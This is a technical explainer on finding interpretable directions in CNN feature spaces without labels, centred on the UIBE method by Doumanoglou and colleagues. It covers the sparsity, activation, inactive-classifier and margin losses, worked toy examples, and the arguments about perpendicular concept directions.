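# Finding interpretable directions in a neural network's feature space without labels

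## What is an interpretable basis, and why look for one without labels?

An interpretable basis is a set of directions in a neural network's internal vector space, each of which corresponds to something a person can name, such as sky, wheel, fur or the colour red. Researchers look for such sets because image-recognition networks are hard to interpret. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the kind that most of this literature studies, takes in a photograph, processes it through anywhere from a few to more than a hundred layers, and returns a class such as "airport". The numbers it computes in between have no stated meaning. With a good basis, an engineer can rewrite those numbers as amounts of recognisable things and check which of them contributed to the answer "airport". The usual way to build a basis starts with images in which people have outlined every concept by hand. Newer methods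 try to find one without these outlines.

### From a photograph to vectors

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. At each position, every filter computes a weighted sum of the input around that position, so a layer with D filters produces a vector of D numbers there. The last spatial layer of ResNet18, a common CNN, has D = 512 and a 7 × 7 grid of positions for an input of the standard size, so one photograph yields 49 vectors of 512 numbers each.

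*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) treats each of these vectors as a point in the same D-dimensional space, the layer's *feature space*. The vector at position p, written x_p, describes one patch of the photograph, so *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls it a *patch embedding*. A few thousand photographs produce a cloud of about a hundred thousand points, and the task is to find the cloud's structure.

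A *direction* is a vector w of length one in this space. Projecting an embedding onto it means computing the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D, a single number that measures how far the embedding extends along w. The simplest directions are the coordinate axes. Projecting onto the i-th axis just returns the output of the layer's i-th unit, so anyone who inspects single units is reading the cloud in its *natural basis*. Every other direction mixes several units in fixed proportions. (In a mathematics textbook a basis of a D-dimensional space has exactly D vectors. Writers on interpretability use the word more loosely, for any set of directions that they use together, and some of their bases have fewer than D members or more.)

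A direction w and a threshold b make a *concept detector*, which returns yes for an embedding x when w·x − b > 0 and no otherwise. For example, a detector in a toy layer with two units might have the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold b = 2. It returns yes for the embedding (3, 1), whose projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and no for (1, 1), whose projection is 1.4. The rule cuts feature space in two with a plane (in more than three dimensions, a hyperplane), and w is the plane's *normal*, the direction perpendicular to it. An engineer who applies the rule at all 49 positions of a photograph gets a small yes-or-no map. The engineer can then enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top to see whether the yes region covers, for instance, the wheels.

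### Learning directions from labelled pictures

The obvious way to find the direction for a concept is to train a classifier on labelled examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) leave the choice of concept to the analyst. To get a direction for "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The normal of the separating plane is the *concept activation vector* (CAV). Collecting the examples can be quick, since Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a search engine for some of their experiments. To measure how much the class "zebra" depends on stripes, they move the activations of each zebra photograph a tiny step along the CAV and compute the fraction of photographs for which the zebra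 score goes up.

A CAV, however, describes a whole image. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer into one vector of H × W × D numbers, where H and W are the height and width of the grid. A CAV therefore belongs to a much larger space than the patch embeddings do, and does not by itself give a detector that can be applied patch by patch. They also warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. With tens of thousands of dimensions and a few dozen photographs, some plane will separate almost any two sets, so the existence of a separating direction is not evidence that the direction means something. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against fresh random images, and discard the concept unless its scores stay reliably away from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent effect.

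Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, work at the level of patches. They use Broden, a collection of images in which annotators have marked objects, parts, materials and so on, mostly down to the pixel. They keep only the objects and parts with at least 10 images each, which leaves 660 concepts and about 30,000 images. To find which concepts each patch embedding contains, often several, they shrink the hand-drawn outlines to the layer's grid. They then train a separate logistic classifier on the embeddings for each concept, with twenty negative examples for each positive one and five rounds of hard negative mining, which concentrates training on informative negatives. They centre each classifier's normal vector, scale it to length one, and use the 660 resulting vectors as their basis.

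What such a basis is good for appears in the next step. In the networks they study, the final score of a class is itself the projection of an embedding (averaged over the image) onto a class vector w_k. Zhou and colleagues rewrite that class vector as a weighted sum of concept directions:

w_k = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + s_n q_n + r

Here the q's are the concept directions, the s's are positive weights, and r is the remainder. The concepts are chosen greedily, each step adding the one that shrinks the remainder most. Because the score is linear, the same sum splits any photograph's score into contributions. For one picture that a network classified as "topiary garden", hedge contributed 21 per cent, palm 7.6, tail 6.6, and the remainder, which no named concept accounts for, 46. Some of that remainder arises because the method allows only a few concepts and no negative weights.

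### What the labels cost

People have to draw the outlines, which is slow work. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports that drawing and checking them took more than an hour and a half per image for the 5,000 finely annotated images in *Cityscapes*, a well-known set of street scenes. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that semi-automatic tools have since cut the time for common urban classes. But the saving does not extend to every kind of picture. Annotating the 2,500 images in *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset, took 11,827 hours, with each image taking between three hours and eight hours forty minutes depending on its difficulty.

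Outlines drawn for one subject also don't carry over to another. Broden labels scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours from the everyday world. Kim and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades retinal damage in diabetic patients. The useful concepts for that network are the signs an eye doctor looks for, not "sofa", and labelling those signs pixel by pixel would be a new project with more expensive annotators. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that this expense recurs with each new domain.

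Even careful labels depend on who drew them. One expert annotated much of ADE20K, a main source of Broden, and *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) compares the expert's labels on 20 images with those of two experienced outsiders. The first outsider's labels differed from the expert's on 58.5 per cent of the pixels and the second's on 75 per cent. Most of the first outsider's disagreement came from skipping objects that the expert had marked. The outsiders outlined an average of 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29. In a second pass six months later, even the expert labelled one region "ground" after first labelling it "snow". A classifier trained on such data learns one person's naming habits along with the concept.

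The most serious limitation of a supervised search is that it returns one direction for each concept on its list and none for anything else. Suppose that a classifier relies on a watermark in the corner of its training photographs. If "watermark" isn't on the list, the basis has no direction for it, and an engineer trying to find out what is wrong with the classifier will examine listed concepts such as hedges and palms instead. A longer list helps only if someone thinks to include the concept that matters. Doumanoglou and colleagues add a subtler limitation, that using one classifier per concept presupposes one direction per concept. If a network represents faces from the front along one direction and faces in profile along another, a single "face" classifier can only give a compromise between them.

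### Does the choice of directions matter?

There would be no need to search for an interpretable basis if all directions were equally interpretable, and for a while there was evidence that they were. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) picked out the images that most strongly activated a given unit, using images the network had not trained on. These images had something in common, as earlier work had led them to expect. But so did the images with the highest projections onto a random direction. In a network for handwritten digits, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and another picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, an early CNN for photographs, the images selected by units and by random directions also looked meaningful. They concluded that the natural basis, in which each direction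 is a single unit, is no better than a random one for inspecting a network, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole.

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this quantitatively in *Network Dissection*. They considered two hypotheses. If interpretable concepts turn up along most directions, rotating the axes should leave the number of interpretable ones about the same. If training instead converges on a special set of axes, rotating them should reduce that number. To count interpretable units, they compared each unit with the annotations in Broden, a dataset of 1,197 concepts they had assembled for the purpose. They set a threshold for each unit that only 0.5 per cent of its outputs, over all positions of all images, exceeded. They enlarged the resulting binary map to the size of the annotation and computed its *intersection over union* (IoU) with each concept, which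 is the area the map and the concept share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, both summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, but they found that other cutoffs left the ranking of networks unchanged. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

They rotated the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 units, in a version trained to recognise 205 kinds of places. They drew a rotation Q uniformly from all rotations of 256-dimensional space and scored the 256 new axes the same way as the originals. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors. When they rotated the axes only part of the way, along the shortest path to Q, the number of unique detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations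 via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one for places and one for objects, and interpretability dropped in both.

The rotation doesn't limit what the network can compute. If the later layers compute g(x), replacing them with g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the same outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the network could be trained without undoing the rotation. They froze the lower layers of AlexNet and retrained the top ones, reaching an accuracy of 51.9 per cent on the original axes and 51.7 per cent on the rotated ones. Two layers can therefore be equally useful for classification but differ greatly in how interpretable their axes are.

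Szegedy and colleagues missed this large effect because they looked only at the few top-ranked images for each direction, while IoU counts every patch above the threshold across the whole dataset. In the longer paper, a head detector in the rotated layer had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit. A direction's top images can share a concept while the images ranked just below them are mixed, and people are good at finding a theme in ten pictures. The rotation test does count a direction as uninterpretable if it matches a concept missing from Broden. But the same limitation applies to the original axes, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 per cent, and Bau and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the choice of basis matters.

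The natural axes may also be special because most CNNs follow each convolution with a rectifier, which acts on each unit separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the axes would change what the rectifier does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*, and notes that features can align with them but need not. The advantage of any particular set of axes seems limited. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tests whether later layers can learn to invert a random rotation, and concludes that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary to reach the same accuracy.

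The rotation test shows that the natural basis is more interpretable than a random one, but not that it is the best available. Bau and colleagues remarked that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units, so another rotation may have axes that are easier to interpret than the units.

### The hypothesis behind the search, and the problem

That hope rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits its current popularity to Elhage and colleagues, who argued for it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their evidence included word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". For vision networks, Doumanoglou and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, mainly cite the success of linear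 probes. A single linear layer on top of a network's frozen upper-layer features often solves semantic tasks well, which requires the concepts to be at least roughly separable by planes. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature has its own universal direction, is almost certainly false for language models. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) finds that in image networks trained on labels, a direction that works for one kind of picture may fail for another.

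If the hypothesis holds well enough, good directions exist, but we still need a way to find them. With labels, we can train a probe to find one. Without labels, we have only a frozen network, whose weights are fixed, and many patch embeddings from unannotated images. We must use these to choose a set of directions w₁, w₂, … and a threshold for each, so that each resulting detector picks out patches that a person would group under one concept. We can name the concepts afterwards by looking at the patches with the highest projections or by comparing the detectors with an annotated dataset.

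Even if she considers only rotations of the natural axes, she has many to choose from, since a rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free angles. She can't use the network's accuracy or the distances between embeddings to choose among them, because every rotation preserves both. She needs a quantity that changes as the axes turn, reaches its best value when they line up with concepts, and can be computed from the embeddings and the frozen network alone.

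## How can the sparsity of yes-or-no detections guide the search?

The number of detectors that return yes for a patch can guide the search. This number changes as the axes rotate, and an engineer can compute it without knowing what each detector detects. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) used it in Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), a method that searches for a rotation of feature space and a set of thresholds such that only a few detectors return yes for each patch.

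### Why most answers should be no

Any one patch of a photograph contains only a handful of the hundreds of things people have names for. A patch that shows a car may also show a wheel and the color red, but it doesn't show a plane or the sky. If the network separates these concepts in its feature space, and each has a good detector, then almost all detectors return no for any given patch. The patch's thresholded code, which has a 1 for every yes and a 0 for every no, is then *sparse*, meaning that it is mostly zeros. A code with exactly one 1 is *one-hot*.

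Detectors trained on labels do behave this way. In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' supervised method to train detectors for a few hundred concepts on ResNet18's features. On average, 3.08 detectors returned yes for a patch, and 95 per cent of patches got at least one yes.

Interpretable bases give sparse codes, so UIBE looks for a basis with sparse codes in the hope that it will be interpretable. But a basis could give sparse codes and still group patches in ways that mean nothing to a person, so someone has to compare the result with human concepts afterwards.

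### An example with three patches

Suppose a layer has two units and produces only three embeddings, equally common: A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (0, 0). A could come from a patch of grass, B from a patch of sand, and C from a patch with neither. For each direction, we *standardise* the projections by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The detector returns yes if the result is above 0.5.

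On the first natural axis, the three patches project to 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the standardised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the detector returns yes for A and B. Turning the axes clockwise by 45 degrees makes them point along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The table lists the standardised projections and the codes for both bases, with (1, 1)/√2 as the first axis of the turned basis.

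| Patch | Natural axes, standardised | Code | Turned axes, standardised | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 0.71, 1.22 | (1, 1) | 1.41, −0.71 | (1, 0) |
| B = (1, −1) | 0.71, −1.22 | (1, 0) | −0.71, 1.41 | (0, 1) |
| C = (0, 0) | −1.41, 0 | (0, 0) | −0.71, −0.71 | (0, 0) |

The natural axes produce three yeses and the turned axes produce two. The turned axes are also easier to interpret, because they have one detector for grass and one for sand, while the first natural detector can only mean "grass or sand". In this case, we can find the better basis by choosing the one with fewer yeses, without knowing which patch was grass.

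Counting alone is not enough for a search, though. Turning the axes clockwise by any angle between about 5 and 85 degrees gives the same codes as turning them by 45. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, improves a score by following its slope, but a count has no slope to follow because a tiny turn usually leaves every code unchanged. UIBE therefore replaces the yes or no with a graded value between 0 and 1.

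### From an embedding to graded answers

Doumanoglou and colleagues take their photographs from the training part of Broden and use the annotations only after the search is over. They take the embeddings from the last layer that still has a spatial grid, after the rectifier.

UIBE projects each embedding x onto every direction, which gives I numbers z_i = w_i·x. In code this is a 1 × 1 convolution, one whose filters cover a single grid position, with D input channels and I output channels. The output has the same grid as the input, but channel i contains the projections onto w_i instead of the outputs of unit i. UIBE allows I to be smaller than D, in which case it leaves the remaining dimensions uninterpreted. All the 2023 experiments use I = D.

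Next, UIBE standardises each projection as in the example, using batch normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the current batch of data. This puts all directions on the same scale, so a basis of 512 directions can share one threshold b and one width M instead of needing 512 of each. After training, the engineer converts b back into a separate threshold for each direction's detector, m_i + s_i b, where m_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of that direction's projections. In the example, the shared threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.90 on the first natural axis and 0.41 on the second.

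The graded answer of detector i comes from the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), applied to the standardised projection ẑ_i:

y_i = σ((ẑ_i − b) / M)

The answer is 0.5 at the threshold, close to 1 far above it and close to 0 far below it. M determines how gradual the change is. The answer reaches 0.99 at 4.6M above the threshold and 0.01 at 4.6M below it. As M shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches a hard threshold. For any M above zero, a small turn of the axes changes the answers slightly, so gradient descent can find turns that lower the loss. After training, the engineer can discard the sigmoid, because y_i > 0.5 is the same condition as ẑ_i > b.

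The directions must stay perpendicular and of length one throughout the search. Doumanoglou and colleagues defend this requirement with an argument about how concepts relate to each other. The directions are the columns of a matrix W, and ordinary gradient steps on its entries would soon violate the requirement. UIBE therefore uses a *parameterisation*, in which the optimiser adjusts unconstrained numbers and a formula converts them into a matrix that always satisfies the requirement. One standard formula is the matrix exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal. In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has one free number, θ, and its exponential is the rotation by the angle θ. In 512 dimensions, it also has as many free numbers as a rotation has angles.

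In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues describe the same computation as a form of clustering. Each detector defines a cluster of the embeddings on the yes side of its plane, and y_i is the degree to which a patch belongs to cluster i. A patch can belong to several clusters or none, and the search is designed to keep the number of clusters per patch small.

### Measuring sparsity with entropy

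UIBE minimises a weighted sum of four quantities, or losses. The *sparsity loss* measures how widely the answers for a patch are spread over the detectors. It first divides each answer by their sum, so that the results add up to one, and then takes the entropy:

q_i = y_i / (y₁ + … + y_I)

L_s = average over patches of H(q), where H(q) = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The entropy is zero if one detector accounts for the whole sum, 1 bit if two detectors share it equally, and log₂ k bits if k detectors do. With 512 detectors the maximum is 9 bits.

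This measure is stricter than counting yeses. Suppose that, for one patch, one of 512 detectors outputs 1 and the other 511 output 0.01. After thresholding, the code is one-hot, the sparsest code that contains a yes. But the 511 small outputs add up to 5.11, and the entropy is 8.2 bits. If they drop to 0.0001, the entropy falls to 0.7 bits. To make the sparsity loss small, UIBE therefore has to find directions for which nearly all detectors output values very close to zero.

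Entropy alone has a serious flaw, because dividing by the sum removes all information about how large the answers are. Suppose three detectors give the answers 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.57 bits. Multiplying all three by 0.35 gives 0.315, 0.0175 and 0.0175. The proportions are the same, so the entropy is too, but no answer reaches 0.5 and all three detectors now return no for the patch. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that a search using entropy alone could end with a basis whose detectors return no for every patch in the dataset.

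### Making at least one answer a firm yes

The *maximum activation loss* is there to prevent this. It resembles the entropy, but has the answers themselves inside the logarithm:

L_ma = average over patches of −Σ q_i log₂ y_i

In the example, the first set of answers has a loss of 0.57, and the set scaled down by 0.35 has a loss of 2.08. The logarithm also helps the optimiser, because the negative logarithm of an answer keeps rising steeply as the answer approaches zero, with a slope of about 1.44/M per unit of projection. A simpler penalty such as 1 − y would be almost flat there, so gradient descent would take very long to raise the answers for a patch whose detectors are all far below their thresholds.

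A short calculation shows what this loss adds. Write S for the sum of the answers. Then y_i = S q_i, and so log₂ y_i = log₂ q_i + log₂ S. Putting this into the formula, and using the fact that the q_i add up to one, gives for each patch

−Σ q_i log₂ y_i = H(q) − log₂ S

The maximum activation loss is therefore the entropy H minus log₂ S, where S is the total answer. If one detector is fully on and the rest are off, H is 0 and S is 1, so the loss is zero. If eight are fully on and the rest are off, H and log₂ S are both 3, so the loss is also zero. The same holds for any other number of fully active detectors. The sparsity loss does distinguish the two examples, since it is 0 in the first and 3 bits in the second.

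Each loss makes up for a weakness in the other. In the 2023 experiments, the sparsity loss has a weight of 2 and the activation loss has a weight of 5, so together they contribute 7H(q) − 5 log₂ S for each patch. When k detectors are fully on, this equals 2 log₂ k, so doubling k always adds 2 to the total.

Gradient descent won't necessarily remove every superfluous yes. Suppose that for one patch, one detector outputs 1, a second outputs a, and the rest output 0. The total penalty is 0 when a = 0 and 2 when a = 1, but it peaks at 3.6 when a ≈ 0.37. If a starts above 0.37, gradient descent pushes it up to a second full yes, even though a no would have a lower penalty. In a real search, all patches share the same directions, so no patch's outputs move independently, but this peak is still a reason to expect codes with a few ones rather than strictly one-hot codes.

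### Patches that contain nothing on the list

The two losses also treat an empty patch very differently from a simple count. With b = 0.5 and M = 0.5, the average entropy of the graded answers on patches A and B is 0.63 bits for the natural axes and 0.43 for the turned ones, which agrees with the count. But C, the empty patch, has two equal projections on the turned axes, so both of its answers are 0.08. Each is a clear no, yet dividing them by their sum gives ½ and ½, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two detectors. On the natural axes, C's answers are 0.02 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.38 bits.

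When we include C, the average entropy is 0.55 bits for the natural axes and 0.62 for the turned ones, so the natural basis scores better. Using the activation loss doesn't reverse this result, at 1.20 against 1.54. Choosing another shared b or M cannot help C on the turned axes, because its two answers stay equal.

UIBE therefore favours bases in which one detector responds to each patch much more strongly than the others, rather than simply minimising the number of yeses. A patch that shows none of the concepts adds a penalty of up to 1 bit of entropy with two detectors and up to 9 bits with 512. This penalty is partly deliberate, because Doumanoglou and colleagues want each patch to have at least one concept assigned to it. The method works best when the basis has enough directions, and the photographs enough recognisable content, for nearly every patch to show a concept.

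### Giving every detector some work

Neither loss favours a basis in which different detectors respond to different patches. If one detector returned a firm yes for every patch and the others always returned no, both losses would be zero, but the basis would be useless. Standardisation rules out this extreme case as long as b is positive, because projections can't all be above their own mean. But with b = 0.5, a single detector can still return yes for up to about 80 per cent of patches. Detectors that never return yes are also a problem, because they make the codes look sparser without providing information about any patch.

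The *inactive classifier loss* sets a minimum for each detector. In the simplest version every detector has the same quota, ν = τ/I, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses:

L_ic = average over detectors of (1/ν) · max(0, ν − average over patches of y_i^γ)

The loss is zero if every detector meets its quota and one if no detector ever returns yes. For τ = 0.9 and 512 detectors, the quota is 0.9/512, or about 0.18 per cent of the patches, so each detector has to return yes for about 176 patches in a collection of 100,000.

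The exponent γ, set to 2.5, keeps weak answers from adding up to a passing grade. A detector that gave an answer of 0.05 for every patch would have an average of 0.05, which is 28 times the quota, without a single yes. Raised to the power of 2.5, its answers shrink to 0.00056 each, a third of the quota, and the loss penalises it. A firm answer of 0.9 still counts as 0.77. (A uniform answer of 0.1 would get past this test, but so much background would be expensive in entropy.)

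The quotas add up to τ. If every detector meets its quota with firm answers, the average number of yeses per patch can't be lower than τ, so this loss sets a minimum for that average, while the sparsity loss pushes it down. Fewer than 90 per cent of patches may still get a yes, because several detectors can fill their quotas with the same patches. Only the other two losses discourage that overlap.

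The original version also lets the engineer set different quotas by dividing the detectors into groups and giving each group its own weight. With two equal groups and weights of 1 and 2, the detectors in one group need twice as many patches as those in the other. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (2024), dropped the groups because the choice made little difference to the results.

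### Keeping the threshold away from the crowd

A poor direction can also produce decisive outputs if M is tiny. For example, suppose two patches have almost identical standardised projections, 0.45 and 0.55, and the threshold is 0.5. With M = 0.5, the detector outputs 0.475 and 0.525, which correctly reflects that it barely distinguishes the patches. With M = 0.01, the outputs become 0.007 and 0.993, which look confident even though the direction hasn't improved.

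The *maximum margin loss* puts a price on this:

L_mm = 1/M

The name comes from the support vector machine, a classifier that places its plane to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. In UIBE a large M has a similar effect, because the answers can be close to 0 or 1 only if the projections lie far from the threshold on both sides. To keep M positive, the optimiser works with a number t and sets M = 1/t², so the loss equals t².

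In the three-patch example, bases that give the same codes have the same number of detections but different margins around the threshold, so we can use the margin to choose among them. The margin is widest at 45 degrees, where the nearest patch is 0.91 standard deviations from the threshold, compared with 0.56 at 20 degrees.

The penalty also affects which directions can succeed in a large basis. If a direction's projections take only two values, with the higher one for just 0.18 per cent of patches, that value lies about 24 standard deviations above the mean after standardisation, so even with M = 4 the detector can give those patches an answer above 0.99. If the projections instead follow a bell curve, hardly any patches lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, and with M = 4 no patch gets a firm yes. Wide margins therefore favour directions along which a small group of patches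 lies far from the rest, as we would expect for a rare but distinct concept.

The four losses conflict with each other. In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues note that the activation loss conflicts with the margin loss, because confident answers are easier to get with a narrow margin, and that a wide margin can also make sparsity harder to achieve. With a weight of 0.5, the margin loss is 0.125 at M = 4, 1 at M = 0.5 and 5 at M = 0.1. The search's final result depends on how much each reduction in M can improve sparsity and confidence.

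### Running the search

The total loss in the 2023 experiments is

L = 2 L_s + 5 L_ma + 5 L_ic + 0.5 L_mm

Doumanoglou and colleagues gave the activation loss more weight than the sparsity loss because, as the scaled-down answers show, a basis can have low entropy and still be meaningless. They set the other weights by intuition. They optimised the total loss with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, at a fixed learning rate of 0.001 for 300 passes through the data. They tried values of τ from 0.3 to 0.9.

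The search starts from the natural basis, with b = 0.5 and t = 0.5, so M is initially 4. With a margin this wide, the detectors' outputs are close to 0.5 and the entropy is near its maximum. For example, a standardised projection of 3 gives an output of 0.65, and a projection of −1 gives 0.41. Starting from the natural axes makes sense because Bau and colleagues found them far more interpretable than random ones. However, the result may depend on this starting point, since gradient descent can stop at a local minimum.

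In 2024 Doumanoglou and colleagues made training more stable by writing both b and M as exponentials, eᵗ, each starting at 0.5. They also replaced the weights chosen by intuition with tuned ones. For ResNet18, an automatic search limited to 100 trials gave weights of 2.6, 2.8, 4.8 and 0.6, in the same order as above, and τ = 0.9. For VGG16, an older CNN, it gave 3.7, 6.7, 5.0 and 1.0, with τ = 0.95.

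The tuning relied on labels. For each trial, they matched the resulting detectors with Broden's annotations, and they kept the settings whose detectors covered the widest range of concepts. They offer these settings as a starting point for datasets without annotations. An engineer who uses them needs no labels of her own, but she relies indirectly on Broden's. It is an open question how well the settings work on images very unlike Broden's, and she can't check this in a comparable way without annotations.

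The resulting codes are sparse but not one-hot. Doumanoglou and colleagues measured this in 2025 for perpendicular directions trained with the four losses, although they replaced the fixed weights with a newer optimisation scheme. With 448 directions on ResNet18, 89 per cent of patches got at least one yes. The average patch got 2.25 yeses, or about 0.5 per cent of the detectors, which is not far from the 3.08 of the supervised detectors on the same network. The average was 3.36 with 1,120 directions on EfficientNet, a more recent CNN, and 3.44 with 1,792 directions on the larger ResNet50. In each network, 10 to 12 per cent of patches got no yes, despite the two losses that penalise empty patches.

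### Sparse codes without a sparse network

Engineers can also build sparsity into a network from the start by penalizing the activity of its units during training. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights until most units are close to zero for most inputs. The penalty changes the features the network learns and may make it less accurate.

UIBE is a *post-hoc* method, meaning it analyses a network after training. The search changes only the directions, b and M. The later layers still receive the original embeddings, so the network's predictions don't change. The embeddings need not be sparse, since a patch can have non-zero projections onto all 512 directions while only two of them exceed their thresholds.

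An engineer can therefore apply UIBE to a network that is already in use and examine the features that produce its predictions, including the wrong ones. But she has to work with whatever structure the network learned. If its embeddings for grass and sand are mixed, no rotation will separate them, whereas a penalty during training might have kept them apart.

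## What does the sparsity criterion assume, and can it single out one basis?

UIBE searches only for perpendicular directions, so it can find an interpretable basis only if the network represents concepts along roughly perpendicular directions. The embeddings must also be sparser in that basis than in any other rotation. Sparse codes don't guarantee this, because several bases can give equally sparse codes, and the sparsest may not be the one a person would choose.

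### Why the directions are perpendicular

In their 2023 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues defend the requirement that directions be at right angles with an argument about pairs of concepts. Their example pairs "car", from the objects car, tree and person, with "red", from the colours red, green and blue. They treat the two as independent, since knowing that a patch shows a car reveals little about its colour. If the two detectors' directions are 60 degrees apart, an embedding that extends 4 units along the car direction also extends 4 × cos 60° = 2 units along the red one. With a threshold of 1.5 for red, the red detector returns yes for this car even if the car is blue. At an angle above 90 degrees, extending along the car direction instead lowers the value along the red one. Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that a basis with other angles cannot be interpretable for independent concepts.

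This argument assumes that the network writes "car" along the same direction that the car detector reads, but the two directions can differ. Suppose a network with two units writes "car" along (1, 0) and "red" along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. A car detector with the direction (0.87, −0.5) does not respond to red, because its inner product with (0.5, 0.87) is zero. A red detector with the direction (0, 1) likewise does not respond to cars. These detectors separate the concepts perfectly, and they are 120 degrees apart. Any perpendicular pair of detectors would mix the concepts.

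If two concepts are independent, then, the reading direction of each must be perpendicular to the writing direction of the other. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes violations of this condition when training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of directions by reconstructing each embedding from a few of them. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other only if the writing directions are too, in which case the two sets coincide. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between reading and writing directions in an autoencoder with more directions than dimensions, where 1 would mean that they coincide. The match was closer for features that overlapped less with others.

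In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) consider networks rather unlikely to encode concepts orthogonally. Doumanoglou and colleagues later dropped their own orthogonality requirement, and their 2025 method learns separate reading and writing directions for each concept.

Perpendicular directions don't guarantee statistically independent projections either. The covariance of two projections is w_iᵀΣw_j, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and this can be far from zero even when w_i·w_j is zero. In the three-patch example with grass and sand, the turned axes are perpendicular, but their projections have a correlation of −0.5. This is expected, since a patch of grass in that example never contains sand.

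### How far apart can exclusive concepts be?

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested how far beyond a right angle directions can be spread, since concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree, might seem to need wider angles. They used gradient descent to place I directions in D dimensions so that the smallest angle between any two was as large as possible (the Tammes problem). With more than 64 directions, the results were close to perpendicular.

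There is an exact answer when I is at most D + 1. The squared length of the sum of all directions can't be negative, so

0 ≤ |w₁ + … + w_I|² = I + (the sum of w_i·w_j over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j)

There are I(I − 1) such pairs, so their average inner product is at least −1/(I − 1). The largest inner product can't be below the average, so the smallest angle is at most arccos(−1/(I − 1)). Cox, King and colleagues (2020), in *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric*, attribute this bound to Rankin and note that only a regular simplex reaches it. Three directions then point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, 109.5 degrees apart. The bound is 90.9 degrees for 64 directions and 90.1 degrees for 512. Once there are at least D + 2 directions, the smallest angle can't exceed 90 degrees, by Rankin's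 other bound.

For one large group of exclusive concepts, requiring right angles changes the angles by less than a degree. But the bound only prevents *all* pairs from being far apart at once. Three exclusive colours could sit 120 degrees apart in a plane of their own. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for 256 such planes, all perpendicular to each other, with 768 directions in total. The bound therefore doesn't explain why a small group like the colours should be at right angles.

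The grass and sand example is a better reason to accept right angles, because its two detectors never both return yes for the same patch even though their directions are perpendicular. A wider angle could leave more room around the thresholds, but the detectors don't need it to give mutually exclusive answers.

### Angles between detectors trained on labels

If interpretable directions are naturally perpendicular, detectors trained on labels should be perpendicular even without a constraint. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this by using Zhou and colleagues' supervised method to train detectors for 660 objects and parts. They trained them on the last spatial layer of ResNet18 and of VGG16, which has 512 dimensions in both networks. The angle between detectors, averaged over every pair, was close to 90 degrees, which they took as support for their assumption.

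However, random directions have nearly the same angles. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the angles between random directions in p dimensions approach a bell curve centered at 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1/√(p − 2) radians. For p = 512, that is 2.5 degrees. They also derive the distributions of the smallest and largest angles, which give the typical extremes for 660 random directions in the last row of the table.

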